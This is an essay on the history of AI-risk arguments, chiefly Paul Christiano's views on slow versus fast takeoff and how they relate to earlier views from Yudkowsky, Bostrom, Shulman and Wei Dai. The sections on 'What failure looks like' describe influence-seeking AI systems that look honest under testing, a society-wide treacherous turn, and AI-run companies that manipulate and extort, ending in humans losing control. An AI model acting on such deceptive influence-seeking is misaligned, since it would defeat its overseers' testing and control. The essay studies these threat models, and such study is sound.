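The essays do not show whether Christiano had always thought this way. In December 2010, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (Christiano, 2010) proposed a way to contain a recursively self-improving AI, but did not discuss how likely such an AI was or how suddenly it would become powerful. Christiano may have expected a sudden takeoff at the time, or may have adopted the premise because it posed an interesting cryptography problem.

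His view of takeoff between that post and the 2014 essays therefore remains uncertain. If he did expect a sudden takeoff in 2010, he changed his mind within the next four years, about five years before Adamczewski wrote about the shift. That would be a real change, and it would weaken any claim that Christiano had held the gradual view from the beginning, but it would not affect the evidence that he held it by 2014.

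### "Prosaic AI alignment"

In the 2014 essays, Christiano says little about how machines come to have the wrong values, beyond suggesting that people choose values that are easy to specify. He filled this gap in "Prosaic AI alignment" (19 November 2016), where he claimed that nobody would know how to align a prosaic AGI, and that building one without any new ideas about intelligence would not necessarily teach anyone how.

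He expected people to train such a system by reinforcement learning, with a reward that a computer can easily calculate. Nobody knew how to write a reward of this kind that represented what people wanted, so Christiano considered what might happen if the reward was profit. His example was a decentralised autonomous organisation, a business that runs on software. A powerful one could outcompete human organisations by producing cheaper goods, but also by influencing government policy and by manipulating or extorting people.

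This is close to the automated PepsiCo of 2014, but adds a training method to explain where the goal comes from. Christiano thought the shareholders of such organisations might capture the profits as long as they kept effective control of the hardware and the reward signal. Even if the organisations reinvested everything, they would probably benefit humanity as long as they were weak enough for existing laws and institutions to govern them. He expected trouble later, when they became much more powerful than their owners and the police, and felt "pessimistic about human prospects in such a world".

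An obvious response is to forbid powerful systems to act autonomously, or to handicap them enough to maintain control. But everyone would have to take part, and anyone who ignored the agreement would gain an economic advantage. Some people might also prefer a world that machines dominate. If the systems were very powerful, even a few defectors might rapidly overtake the honest majority, whose machines would be handicapped. Christiano compared the situation to that of nuclear weapons, and thought humanity could probably handle it, but with a significant risk of trouble.

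He then listed conditions that would make the situation especially risky:

- AI progress is surprisingly rapid.
- Alignment proves surprisingly difficult.
- Politics is tense or dysfunctional.
- Other things are going wrong at the same time.
- Many separate groups are developing AI.
- There is a large "hardware overhang", meaning a stock of computing power that new software could suddenly put to use.

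Rapid progress and a hardware overhang were also reasons for concern in the older argument. Bostrom needed something like them to get from a flawed system to a catastrophe, whereas Christiano treated them as making an existing danger worse. This is good evidence that Christiano had not dismissed fast progress by 2016 and that his case did not depend on it. But his argument still makes some assumptions about speed. The defectors are dangerous because they may overtake the majority before it can respond, and a slower process would give institutions more time to enforce the agreement.

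The only explicit probability Christiano gave for prosaic AGI was a reasonable chance, "greater than 10%", that people would build it. The figure does not refer to catastrophe. It is only a lower bound, so someone could accept it and still think that AGI would probably require new insights. Christiano saw no convincing arguments against prosaic AGI, and he thought thirty years of experience had shown that learning algorithms with a lot of computation could do surprisingly well. He added that a researcher in 1990 who was forced to describe a concrete way to build AGI could easily have put 10–20% on the same group of possibilities.

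Even a modest probability of prosaic AGI can justify a large research effort. Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as important if AI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later, and he thought early arrival made prosaic AGI much more likely. Suppose, to use an invented number, that AI has a 20% chance of arriving within 15 years. If an hour of work is worth 10 units then and 1 unit otherwise, its expected value is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 units. Early arrival, though less likely, contributes 2 of these units, or about 71%. Christiano's decision to focus on prosaic AGI is therefore weak evidence about whether he expected AGI to be prosaic.

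He also thought the work could start at once, even though nobody knew the details of the future system. In the worst case, each possible design would need a completely different solution. If the most likely design had a one-in-four chance of being the right one, researchers already working on it could become at most four times as productive by waiting to learn the actual design. He argued that researchers could already write code that might become prosaic AGI with enough computing power and adjustment, but could not yet write any code that would implement the existing alignment proposals.

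Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible and that a safe system would require a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that nobody could be confident it was infeasible, since that is a claim about every solution anyone might find. If it were infeasible, that would be important to know, because people would have to rely on coordination to prevent a catastrophe. He and MIRI could therefore disagree about which research to do without disagreeing about how suddenly AI would become powerful.

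### Why the argument could still be news in 2019

Christiano's essays were public, but many people in the field may not have known them. He published the May 2014 essay on his personal blog. A link to it on the Effective Altruism Forum, dated 15 May 2014, has 21 points and no comments. This does not show how many people read the blog itself, but it is no evidence that the argument was widely discussed.

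The August essay reached other audiences, but mostly not as an argument about danger. Its title mentions neither risk nor alignment, and Christiano expected the effects on growth and wages to be positive on balance. The introduction to the reprint captured by urlscan describes the third prediction as machines' decisions "playing a part in shaping the future", which sounds fairly harmless. The excerpt for donors keeps the sentence about human values but omits the explanation of how machines might displace them. Commenters on one copy of the essay did not discuss PepsiCo and argued instead about whether low interest rates on 30-year government bonds were compatible with a coming boom.

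Christiano also wrote a blog on Medium. On a page called *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, he described it as speculations on the design of safe AI systems and mentioned a grant from the Future of Life Institute. People who wanted technical proposals had good reason to read the blog, but it was a less obvious place to look for a general case for concern. In 2018, a researcher who followed his work complained that Medium made discussions hard to read. The researcher also told Christiano that his writings tended to be harder to understand and easier to misunderstand than those of anyone else with whom the researcher had discussed alignment at length online.

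This complaint answered a comment about Christiano's own reluctance to publish. "I'm generally conflicted about how much to try to communicate publicly", he had written about the early stages of his thinking. He was reluctant because his thinking changed frequently and the concepts were fuzzy, but he had settled on a medium amount of communication because the potential benefits seemed large. The comment is certainly his, because its writer refers to Christiano's post on corrigibility as his own and another participant addresses him as Paul.

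The comment makes it likely that Christiano's public writing was incomplete, but it does not show what was missing. The discussion was about corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it and stay in control, and about a technical method for achieving it. Christiano did not say that he had withheld his reasons for worrying about AI, and he had published several of them. His remark about frequent changes is also a reason not to read his later views into his earlier essays.

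In late 2018, Christiano's older work began to reach more of the people working on alignment. The Alignment Forum, a website for technical research, republished "Prosaic AI alignment" with a note that the next essay in the series would appear on Thursday 22 November. The first year after 2016 in which that date fell on a Thursday was 2018, so the essay was republished almost exactly two years after it first appeared. Earlier that year, Christiano (2018) had argued at length in *Takeoff speeds* that a slow takeoff was more likely than a fast one. Ngo published his list of arguments in January 2019, and "What failure looks like" followed in March. Someone who started reading the forum that winter could have come across all of these within a few months, and would have had little reason to suspect that Christiano had described the automated PepsiCo in 2014.

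## What Christiano rejected and what he kept, from 2018 on

Christiano published "Takeoff speeds", his main argument against a discontinuity, on 24 February 2018. The essay leaves much of the older case for AI risk unchallenged. In the introduction, Christiano set aside the question of whether there would be an intelligence explosion because he thought one very likely. Yudkowsky had asked in a 2013 paper, "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", whether using intelligence to improve intelligence brings high enough returns to set off an explosion. Christiano wrote that he disagreed with many of the paper's claims but accepted its central thesis.

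He therefore rejected the jump but kept the acceleration, as he had in August 2014. The essay added replies to opposing arguments and a test that could show he was wrong.

### A test for slow takeoff

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Growth averages about 19% a year in a four-year doubling and 100% in a one-year doubling. He also expected an eight-year doubling (about 9% a year) before a two-year doubling (about 41%). In the fast takeoff he was arguing against, growth would go from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period at 30%.

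The four-year doubling has to end before the one-year doubling begins. Without this condition, every takeoff would count as slow, because if output never falls, it also doubles over any four-year period that contains a one-year doubling.

AI Impacts points out that people had generally not specified what would count as a takeoff. Christiano's test is much clearer, but it measures AI only through its effect on the economy, so it doesn't detect a very capable system that nobody deploys.

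A comment on *a slow takeoff might still look fast* uses a simple model to show how quick a slow takeoff can be. The model assumes that AI can fully replace human workers, so total output is the sum of human and AI output, and that AI output triples every year. If humans produce 1 unit and AI produces about 1% of that, the total is barely more than 1 unit. Four years later, AI produces as much as humans, so the total has roughly doubled to 2 units, and ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling. Over the next year, AI output triples again and the total rises from 2 units to 4, which is the first one-year doubling. The takeoff counts as slow because a four-year doubling came first, even though AI went from 1% of human output to 300% in five years.

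If AI output quadruples every year instead, total output first doubles within a single year when it rises from 1.5 units to 3. In the four years before that, it grew by only about half, or somewhat more if human output also grew at its ordinary rate, so this takeoff is fast. Most people would call even growth well below the boundary between slow and fast takeoff an explosion.

Christiano thought the real disagreement was about what the world would look like before superintelligent AI. He expected AI that could bring 50% growth to arrive some years before AI that could bring 100% growth, so the most powerful systems would appear in a world that weaker ones had already transformed. He thought people on the other side imagined a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. A slow takeoff would give researchers and governments only a few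 years to react, and he thought they could easily waste those years if they had not prepared.

### The arguments for a jump

Christiano's own argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would already transform the world, bringing almost as much growth and military power. In a companion post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he named nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception to this kind of reasoning. He thought the best argument against him was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees.

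Humans and chimpanzees diverged only a few million years ago and have similar brains, but only humans build nuclear power stations. If AI develops the same way, the slightly worse system will be nearly useless, like a chimpanzee. Christiano replied that evolution selected for reproductive success, not usefulness, and that a quantity nobody is optimising can change very suddenly. AI developers will be optimising for usefulness from the start, so usefulness should rise more smoothly.

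He expanded on this reply later in 2018, in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He said that people once thought chess used all of human intelligence, yet a computation much smaller than an insect's brain can play it better than any human. Science clearly makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but nobody knows how much better. Christiano found it quite conceivable that an AI only as smart as a crow, but designed for science, would far outcompete human scientists.

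He also argued that the comparison can provide only limited evidence. Suppose his explanation had a 50% chance of being right beforehand, meaning a 50% chance that evolution would produce such a leap even if intelligence normally improves smoothly. The leap is then at most twice as likely if intelligence is prone to jumps as if it isn't, so it can at most double the odds. Someone who began with a 20% probability of jumps should end with no more than 33%. If the explanation had only a 5% chance of being right, the same leap could multiply the odds by twenty and take that person to 83%. These numbers are invented, and the dispute is largely about whether 50% or 5% is closer. Ngo later criticised the reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, but wrote that his criticisms had moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

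Another argument for a jump is that general intelligence depends on a "secret sauce", a single insight without which nothing works. Christiano thought this was uncommon in the history of technology, and that past successes in AI had depended relatively little on key insights. He asked the other side for its best examples. When he and Yudkowsky discussed the essay in 2021, Yudkowsky gave some, including fission weapons and AlphaGo.

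A related argument concerns universality, the point at which a system can go on learning whatever it needs. An AI just short of that point might be weak, while one just past it might be unstoppable. Christiano answered that if universality is so helpful, developers will accept higher costs or slower systems to reach it as early as possible, so the first universal systems will be weak. He suspected that people could already build universal systems, but only extremely slow ones. He said this suspicion was too complicated to defend there, and he did not rest his case on it.

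On recursive self-improvement, Christiano replied that before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. He accepts that AI will speed up its own improvement and denies only that this starts at full strength. His view requires the mediocre stage to last for years, which the reply doesn't show. He gave a reason to expect this in 2021, when he told Filan that the cost of getting a given result from AI falls by half in something like a year. This halving hardly matters while AI does little of the world's work. Once AI systems can replace researchers and other workers, running twice as many for the same money is more like doubling the workforce. Even allowing for bottlenecks, Christiano expected only one to five years between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete. Filan described this as recursive self-improvement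 on the scale of a whole society.

The essay deals with several other arguments in the same way, by looking for a stage in between:

- *Deployment.* Companies are slow to adopt today's AI, whereas a very powerful AI could spread quickly. Christiano expected systems that take an intermediate time to deploy.
- *Training.* An AI might be useless during a long training run and powerful at the end. Christiano replied that if a project can raise a sum of money to train an AI that could take over the world, somebody could have raised half as much six months earlier for a slightly worse AI, and earned enormous profits in the meantime.
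- *Accident.* General AI might appear as a by-product of other work. He expected people to see it coming and invest heavily.
- *Understanding.* An AI's grasp of the world might suddenly click into place. He wrote that he did not yet understand this argument.

These replies depend on the second premise, that a slightly worse system will earn money or change the world in proportion to how well it works. It is harder to be sure of this than to believe that such a system will exist. Nuclear weapons give a reason for doubt, because a slightly worse bomb may not explode at all.

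Christiano remained open to the possibility of a fast takeoff. He wrote the essay partly to get someone to state the argument for one in a form that made sense to him. When a commenter suggested that a new algorithm might suddenly make a whole class of problems far easier, he answered that if this were common, it would probably change his view a lot. A participant in a later discussion put Christiano's odds at 70% for a soft takeoff and 30% for a hard one.

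Some readers of the essay reported changing their minds as it happened, which is rare in this history. One moved towards expecting a continuous takeoff because of the section on chimpanzees. Another moved away from it, having expected stronger arguments from Christiano. A later reviewer thought the essay had significantly shifted many people's opinions, but gave no number. Part of the 2019 shift was therefore probably a real change of mind among Christiano's readers, even though the essay didn't mark one for Christiano.

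### A slow failure and a sudden one

On 17 March 2019 Christiano posted *What failure looks like*, originally titled "More realistic tales of doom". He wanted to replace the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage. The post contains two stories about what happens if people fail to make AI systems try to do what humans want. It does not estimate how likely that failure is.

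The first story is about measurement. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different kinds of persuasion and keep whatever works. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether a vote brought about the society he hoped for. Similarly, reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime. Machine learning can search through huge numbers of strategies for reaching a measurable goal, so it will widen the gap between tasks with easily measured results and tasks without them.

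Companies, police forces and legislatures will therefore pursue stand-ins for what people want. Profit is a fair stand-in for value to consumers until the best ways to raise it become manipulation, extortion and theft. Complaints to the police may fall because the police suppress them. For a while people will notice such problems and improve the measures. Eventually the system will be too complicated for people to understand by reasoning, and repairs will also rely on trial and error to improve something measurable. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because for a time they really will be getting richer. A country that slows down will fall behind economically and militarily.

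In the second story, developers train AI by searching through many possible systems and keeping those that perform well. A system that understands the world and wants influence for its own sake will also perform well, since that is how it gains influence. Testing may not remove such a system, because if developers favour systems that seem honest and straightforward, an influence-seeker's best strategy is to seem that way. Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seekers, but he thought it very plausible that it would do so by default. He was somewhat reassured that training modifies systems gradually, so a system might acquire roughly the right goals before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

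In Christiano's scenario, influence-seeking systems would mostly be useful and look harmless as long as people could recover from a failure. There might be accidents, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears. But if people handled the small accidents well, they might never get a medium-sized warning. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster would strike when society depended too heavily on automation to recover. A few systems would fail, the disturbance would push others outside the conditions they were trained in, and the influence-seekers would have more to gain from the aftermath than from continued cooperation. Christiano also described a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order one day and nothing happens.

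### What was new in the 2019 post

Christiano wrote that "None of the concerns in this post are novel", and his earlier essays support this for the first story. That story's profit-seeking companies go back to the automated PepsiCo he described in August 2014, and their manipulation and extortion go back to his 2016 essay on prosaic alignment. The phrase "going out with a whimper" uses a distinction he had borrowed from Bostrom in May 2014.

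The new part of Christiano's 2019 account is its explanation of why people would fail to correct the problem. In 2014 he had mostly relied on their indifference and on the number of machines. In the 2019 version people do try, but they fail because they can check their corrections only against measurable results, the same results that misled them. This partly answers the objection that a gradual failure would leave plenty of time for repairs.

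The second story differs more from the earlier essays. Its influence-seeking systems have goals that nobody chose, whereas the AI systems in those essays have goals that people gave them. In 2019 Christiano also described a possible ending in which humans lose control altogether in a "rapid phase transition". In August 2014 he had thought the influence of human values was unlikely to decline in discrete jumps.

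A reviewer of *What failure looks like* recognised the second story as Bostrom's treacherous turn, spread across many of society's systems instead of concentrated in one. The comparison is a good one, although the sudden change is in how badly society would suffer if the systems failed together, and none of them has to become suddenly more capable. So between 2014 and 2019 Christiano's public account moved closer to the older argument in one important respect, the opposite of what we would expect if he had been abandoning it.

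The same reviewer pointed to an earlier essay by Christiano, "Why might the future be good?" (2013). On the reviewer's reading, the essay and the first story are both about the whole economy taking off, and about how far the system will keep to human values before it can lock its values in. Christiano's answer, on this reading, was "mostly" in 2013 and "not" in 2019. If that is right, he already had the gradual picture in 2013 and was more hopeful about it. But the 2019 answer applies only to a world that has failed at alignment, so the two essays may conflict less than they seem to. Christiano had also published his worries about machine values by August 2014, so any loss of hope probably began well before the shift that others noticed.

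Christiano called a fast takeoff a possible "key risk factor" in the 2019 post, but he wanted an argument that didn't depend on one. He expected a fast enough takeoff to look more like the stereotype, with the same basic problems arising inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world. When a reader suggested further scenarios, he explained that he had left such things out to show what failure would look like if the world otherwise carried on as usual. He wanted people to be able to distinguish objections to the existence of any risk from objections to things that would make it worse, such as a fast takeoff or a war.

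### Christiano's accounts of his own views

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Robert Wiblin asked Christiano why he had come to think alignment was important and how his views had changed. Christiano said he had started from a utilitarian concern for very large future populations, and had then asked what could permanently alter the course of civilisation. His two main answers were that humanity could die out, or that control could pass to entities that want something else and are hard to dislodge. He thought the second would most likely happen through people handing over control to AI systems with different values. He said this was how he "got to thinking about AI many years ago". He examined how people actually build AI only afterwards, and became convinced that there was a real technical difficulty.

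Christiano was recalling this without an exact date, but his account agrees with what he published. His 2014 essays are about values that entrench themselves, and he covered the technical difficulty in full in 2016. He reported adding a reason, and his answer does not mention a time when his worry was a sudden takeoff.

In the interview, he did reject the idea that the first developers of advanced AI would have a huge advantage, though he called it conceivable. He thought it more likely that many other systems would be almost as good as theirs. An AI could not take over every vulnerable computer on the internet, for example, because much dumber AIs would already have done so.

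Christiano's spoken claims are less precise than his essays. He told Wiblin that competitive pressure "in some sense, is the only reason there's a problem", but that remark is misleading on its own. A little later he estimated that maybe a third of the problem would remain without such pressure, because most people want nicer things soon.

AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* took place on 13 August 2019 and was one of the four interviews that Shah summarised. In it, Christiano guessed that failure to align AI made the future about 10% worse in expectation. He said that the figure was made up and that he would give different numbers if asked again. "My views are shifting all over the place", he said, adding that his inconsistency from one day to the next was large compared with the real changes. A difference of a few percentage points between two interviews is therefore no evidence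 that he changed his mind.

The 10% assumed that things could go well in several ways. Christiano put the odds at roughly two to one that alignment was a non-trivial problem. If it was, people might still solve it in advance, cope with it as they went along, or decline to build systems that would destroy what they valued. If failure would mean losing the entire future, a two-thirds chance of a real problem and a total risk of 10% imply a chance of about 15% that all these safeguards would fail if the problem was real. He thought even unaligned AI was probably not that bad, so the chance of failure could be higher than 15% with the same total risk.

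He also separated two arguments for pessimism. One is that people may be unable to distinguish AIs that do the right thing from AIs that only appear to, even if they know what the right thing is. The other is that people may have no test for the right thing. These arguments match the two stories in the post he had written five months earlier. He thought neither justified a very high probability of disaster, so by his own account he was less worried about misalignment than the researchers at MIRI and more worried than almost everyone else.

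Two years later his estimate was much the same. He told Filan that failure to align AI made the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation. He still expected that, by default, the world would "gradually drift off the rails", with humans in the position of a rich person whose instructions somehow never lead to anything. He expected the drift to be gradual because he did not think people would resist very hard. If they did, there could be violent conflict, and by then AI systems would probably be running most of the important armed forces.

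Christiano was less uncertain about how the transition would go than about when it would begin. He expected one to five years between AI that doubles productivity and AI that makes humans obsolete, and guessed that Yudkowsky would see a good chance of only about a month. He noted that his own estimate was relatively long by the standards of people who work on alignment, and still crazily short by anyone else's.

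In the 2023 interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel mentioned Shulman's idea that an intelligence explosion might compress a thousand years of intellectual progress into about a month. Christiano called his own view perhaps less extreme. He expected AI development to be very fast by default, but described it as taking years. He had held this position since at least 2018.

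His forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive may have moved more. In 2021 he gave AI that could take over most human jobs a 5–10% chance of arriving within ten years, about 25% within twenty and about 50% within forty. In 2023 his figures were 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. If both sets refer to similar systems, the chance for around 2040 rose from about 25% to 40%, which is a large change even for numbers he makes up on the spot. But a person can expect advanced AI sooner without expecting a jump.

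### Whether the years since 2018 count as evidence

In 2025, commenters on a short post by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris disagreed about whether anything since "Takeoff speeds" had helped settle the dispute. One asked what evidence from the previous eight years could have changed anyone's mind. This commenter remembered the old debate as being about how fast progress would be once AI was much more advanced than any existing system. World output had not doubled in four years, or in one, and AI had not discernibly affected it. Takeoff in Christiano's sense had therefore not started, and there had been little chance to see whether it would be slow.

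Another commenter replied that the old debate had oversimplified takeoff by treating it as the time between general AI and superintelligence. The commenter said that current systems fell short of general AI but had abilities that most people would once have taken as proof of it, and were already making programmers and mathematicians more productive. On this view, takeoff had begun under conditions that nobody had modelled.

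The first commenter did not think the conditions were so different. Christiano had predicted that the most powerful AI would arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed, and the world of 2025 clearly had not been transformed in that way. Anyone who thought takeoff had begun, or who expected superintelligence within a few years, was therefore describing what Christiano would call a fast takeoff. The commenter held neither view. Elsewhere, someone quoted the same definition and concluded that the world was in the early stages of a slow takeoff.

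In an earlier online discussion, Christiano said that Yudkowsky expected weak AI systems to have very little impact, while he himself expected a major one, so he would treat greater impact as stronger evidence for his view. Such evidence can build up long before output doubles, but it is weak at first because both sides expect weak systems to have some effect.

How strongly ordinary economic growth counts against Christiano's prediction of a slow takeoff depends on when one expects explosive growth. Suppose someone in 2025 expected 2030 to be the first year in which world output doubles. For the takeoff to be slow, output would first have to double over a four-year period, at the latest from the start of 2026 to the end of 2029. If it grew by only 3% in 2026, it would have to grow by about 25% in each of the next three years. After a second year of 3% growth, it would have to grow by about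 37% in each of the remaining two. Every ordinary year therefore makes a slow takeoff noticeably less likely for this person. For someone who expects output to first double within a year in the 2040s, an ordinary year in the 2020s is almost no evidence either way.

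## Whether Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Wei Dai had other reasons from the start

Christiano joined a discussion that others had begun, and Wei Dai's objection to Ngo in January 2019 was about those earlier people. Dai believed that many of the supposedly newer reasons had been there from the start. He thought they might have looked new because people had later failed to write them up clearly, or had stressed them less than the danger of maximisers.

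Dai cited two of Yudkowsky's ideas, *coherent extrapolated volition* and the older *SysOp scenario*, and the early preference for a singleton. People had wanted a singleton partly because they expected a local intelligence explosion. Dai wrote that they, himself included, had also feared that competition among many AIs might lead to unavoidably bad outcomes. He did not claim that this explained everything, and later in the same exchange he said that the changes Ngo had listed were real and not entirely a matter of emphasis.

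### Two plans for a good superintelligence

In 2004 Yudkowsky published coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for what a superintelligent AI should do. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, had thought for longer and were closer to the people they wished to be, and it would act where those wishes agreed. One of his aims was to stop even well-meaning programmers from imposing their own morality on the whole future.

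This is a response to what Ngo called the human safety problem, that no human would use absolute power well. So Dai is right that Yudkowsky had this worry early, about fifteen years before Ngo listed it.

The SysOp scenario dates from around 2000. In it, a superintelligence manages all the matter within human reach, much as an operating system manages a computer. People can do what they like, but any attempt to hurt someone against their will fails. Dai described this as replacing the laws of physics with rules that lack some of their vulnerabilities. The worry behind it resembles Ngo's fifth argument, about misuse and vulnerabilities, because under ordinary physics, one malicious person with powerful technology can do enormous harm.

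Both ideas are weaker evidence about the case for AI *risk*. They describe what a good superintelligence would do, and in the SysOp scenario the danger comes from people and AI is the remedy. Collier recalls in *More Was Possible* that Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) in 2000 to build a superintelligence, and only afterwards became more concerned about the dangers. Both ideas also assume a system powerful enough to carry out its decisions everywhere. They show that Yudkowsky had thought about misuse and human failings, but they give no reason for concern to someone who doubts that such a system will ever exist.

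### Competition as a reason to want a singleton

The preference for a singleton is closer to the arguments of 2019. If many AIs or their owners compete, those that sacrifice the least for human values may grow fastest, and none can safely stop competing. A single decision-maker could end the competition. This reason for wanting a singleton does not depend on how likely one is.

In 2008, a commenter on *Singletons Rule OK*, one of Yudkowsky's posts in his debate with Hanson, argued that uncertainty about morality favours a singleton. The commenter said that on many moral views a good future requires a singleton, and that a mistaken singleton can dissolve itself, whereas "a colonization wave of replicators cannot be recalled". The comment supports Dai's description of the discussion at the time, but not his description of any particular person's reasons.

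Dai's 2019 account of his own reasons is a recollection, and one of his early questions gives a different impression. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a strategy series from the early 2010s, quotes him asking in what direction to nudge the future to get the most from "a positive intelligence explosion". Anyone who knew only that question would have taken him for an ordinary supporter of the older argument. The question doesn't contradict his recollection, though, because he said in 2019 only that the explosion was not the sole reason for wanting a singleton.

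In 2002 Bostrom published a list of existential risks that included both a badly programmed superintelligence and the gradual erosion of human values through evolution. He developed the second idea in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), where he asked whether competition among advanced minds would preserve what people care about.

Bostrom described two ways the future could go badly without a malicious AI or a jump in capability. In one, uploaded minds (human minds running on computers) hand over their mental functions one by one to standard modules that do the job better. Eventually nobody conscious is left, although the economy continues to grow. In the other, minds remain conscious but lose play, art and idle pleasure, because those that spend all their time working outcompete the rest. Bostrom concluded that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent such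 outcomes, and he thought this would take a singleton (a single decision-making authority at the highest level).

Bostrom published an argument about gradual loss in 2004, ten years before Christiano's essays on the subject, but the mechanism is different. In Bostrom's paper, minds lose what is valuable through selection, while in Christiano's essays, automated companies pursue the wrong goals because people chose goals that were easy to specify. Bostrom's argument is closer to what Christiano wrote about competition than to what he wrote about alignment.

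Bostrom returned to the subject in the chapter of *Superintelligence* on multipolar scenarios. He compared human workers to horses, which early machines made more useful and later machines replaced. Machine workers can be copied cheaply, so their numbers could grow until wages barely cover the cost of running another copy. People who own capital might become very rich, but Bostrom repeated his worry from 2004 that such an economy could end up with nobody to enjoy the wealth.

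The chapter mainly addresses readers who hope that a balance of power would keep everyone safe, and the book's conclusion depends little on it. Bostrom's argument from a decisive strategic advantage to catastrophe would be the same without it. If takeoff were not fast, the chapter would still show that a multipolar future could go badly, but Bostrom did not claim there that it would go badly by default. A reader in 2014 could fairly have treated competition as a side issue, because Bostrom treats it as one in the book, even though he had been writing about it for over a decade.

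Carl Shulman, whom Christiano credited with many of the detailed points in his August 2014 essay, also combined competition with an intelligence explosion. In a 2010 paper on brain emulations, he considered groups of copies of the same person whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. Competition would favour such groups because they coordinate well. He thought they might override human values, but might also help solve global coordination problems. In another 2010 paper, he and Anders Sandberg argued that if software is the last obstacle to human-level AI, plenty of hardware may already exist when someone overcomes it, so the transition could be abrupt.

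Shulman also wrote about competition between the states that build AI. The philosopher David Chalmers had pointed out that humanity might be able to produce an intelligence explosion but choose to prevent or slow it. Shulman (2011) answered that a lead in AI might bring overwhelming military advantage, so an arms race could push states into research they knew to be very dangerous. He proposed studying this with existing theory and evidence on nuclear weapons. The competition in this paper is a race towards an intelligence explosion, so Shulman belongs both with the early writers who worried about competition and with those who worried about explosions. He seems to have still taken the possibility of an explosion seriously in 2023, judging by the idea of his that Patel put to Christiano.

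### How much an early mention proves

Yudkowsky alone had written hundreds of posts by 2010. Later readers can find a precedent for almost anything in that much writing, and a reason he mentioned may have mattered little to him.

A whole paper about an argument can be much stronger evidence that the argument mattered to its author than a mention is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a prolific author has a 90% chance of mentioning an argument that matters to them and a 50% chance of mentioning one that doesn't. Someone who starts with even odds that the argument mattered should move only to 64% on finding a mention. If the author has a 30% chance of writing a whole paper about an argument that matters to them and a 2% chance of writing one about an argument that doesn't, the same person should move to 94% on finding a paper.

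By this standard, there is strong evidence that Bostrom took harmful competition seriously by 2004. There is also strong evidence that Yudkowsky cared about the human safety problem, because he designed a proposal around it. There is less evidence that fear of competition motivated Yudkowsky, or that it motivated Dai as much as Dai remembered.

The Singularity Institute's plan to build an AI does not distinguish very well between its founder's possible reasons, though actions are sometimes better evidence than writing. Someone who expected a local intelligence explosion would want to build a safe AI before anyone built a dangerous one, and so would someone who feared endless competition and thought a singleton was the cure. But someone who feared competition and did not expect one project to pull ahead would have had little reason to think that a small institute could create a singleton,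 and would probably have worked on treaties or other institutions instead. The plan therefore suggests that the intelligence explosion was the main reason in practice, whatever else the founder worried about.

### The debate with Hanson

In a chapter on AI and global risk from around 2006, Yudkowsky wrote that one of the most critical points about AI was that its intelligence might increase extremely fast, and he gave recursive self-improvement as the obvious reason to suspect this. He defended this view against Hanson from 2008. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later assessment of the debate, quotes his own summary, which uses "FOOM" to mean a fast, local increase in capability, over weeks or hours instead of years or decades. He said the resulting AI would be far smarter than anything else around and could soon deliver technology that would take humans decades, probably including full-scale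 molecular nanotechnology.

Scott Alexander recalls in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Hanson expected something more like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many people inventing and improving technologies over decades. Hanson did not deny that AI would eventually improve AI. Christiano later pointed out that in *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson speculates about AI systems that double their productivity within a few weeks, only a few years after the first brain emulations. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about what would happen first and whether one project would leave the others behind.

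The book that collects Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson also contains a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate and Yudkowsky's 2013 report, "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics". He was still developing the argument five years after the original posts. An opening note in the report relaxes one assumption. Yudkowsky explains that he writes "agency" instead of "agent" to include well-coordinated groups, so he was not presupposing a single intelligence. But the report gives no sign that he had lost interest in the intelligence explosion.

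Comparing these texts with later ones can make a difference between people look like a change of mind. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* puts a 2008 explanation by Yudkowsky next to Christiano's 2019 post "What failure looks like" to illustrate the claim that "views on AI risk have totally changed since 2008". The two passages show how different the arguments a newcomer would meet were in those two years. But different people wrote them, and both could have kept their views throughout.

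### Why self-improvement took up so much space

Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI have since said that they emphasized recursive self-improvement early on because of the audience they had at the time. In 2022, Soares and Bensinger replied in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* to critics who took this emphasis as a sign of poor reasoning. They wrote that many people around 2008 believed that general AI was impossible, that it could not exceed humans by much, or that it would naturally be good. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected computing to improve at its usual pace even after AIs could do the research. Recursive self-improvement was a simple reply to everyone who expected AI to stay near the human level or change little, and the important conclusion was that a sufficiently smart AI would quickly leave humans far behind.

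Soares and Bensinger accept that Yudkowsky's best guesses before the success of deep learning, the method behind current AI systems, included a *seed AI*, a small and well-understood program that takes over the work of improving itself. But they deny that this was the important conclusion or the main reason for all the discussion.

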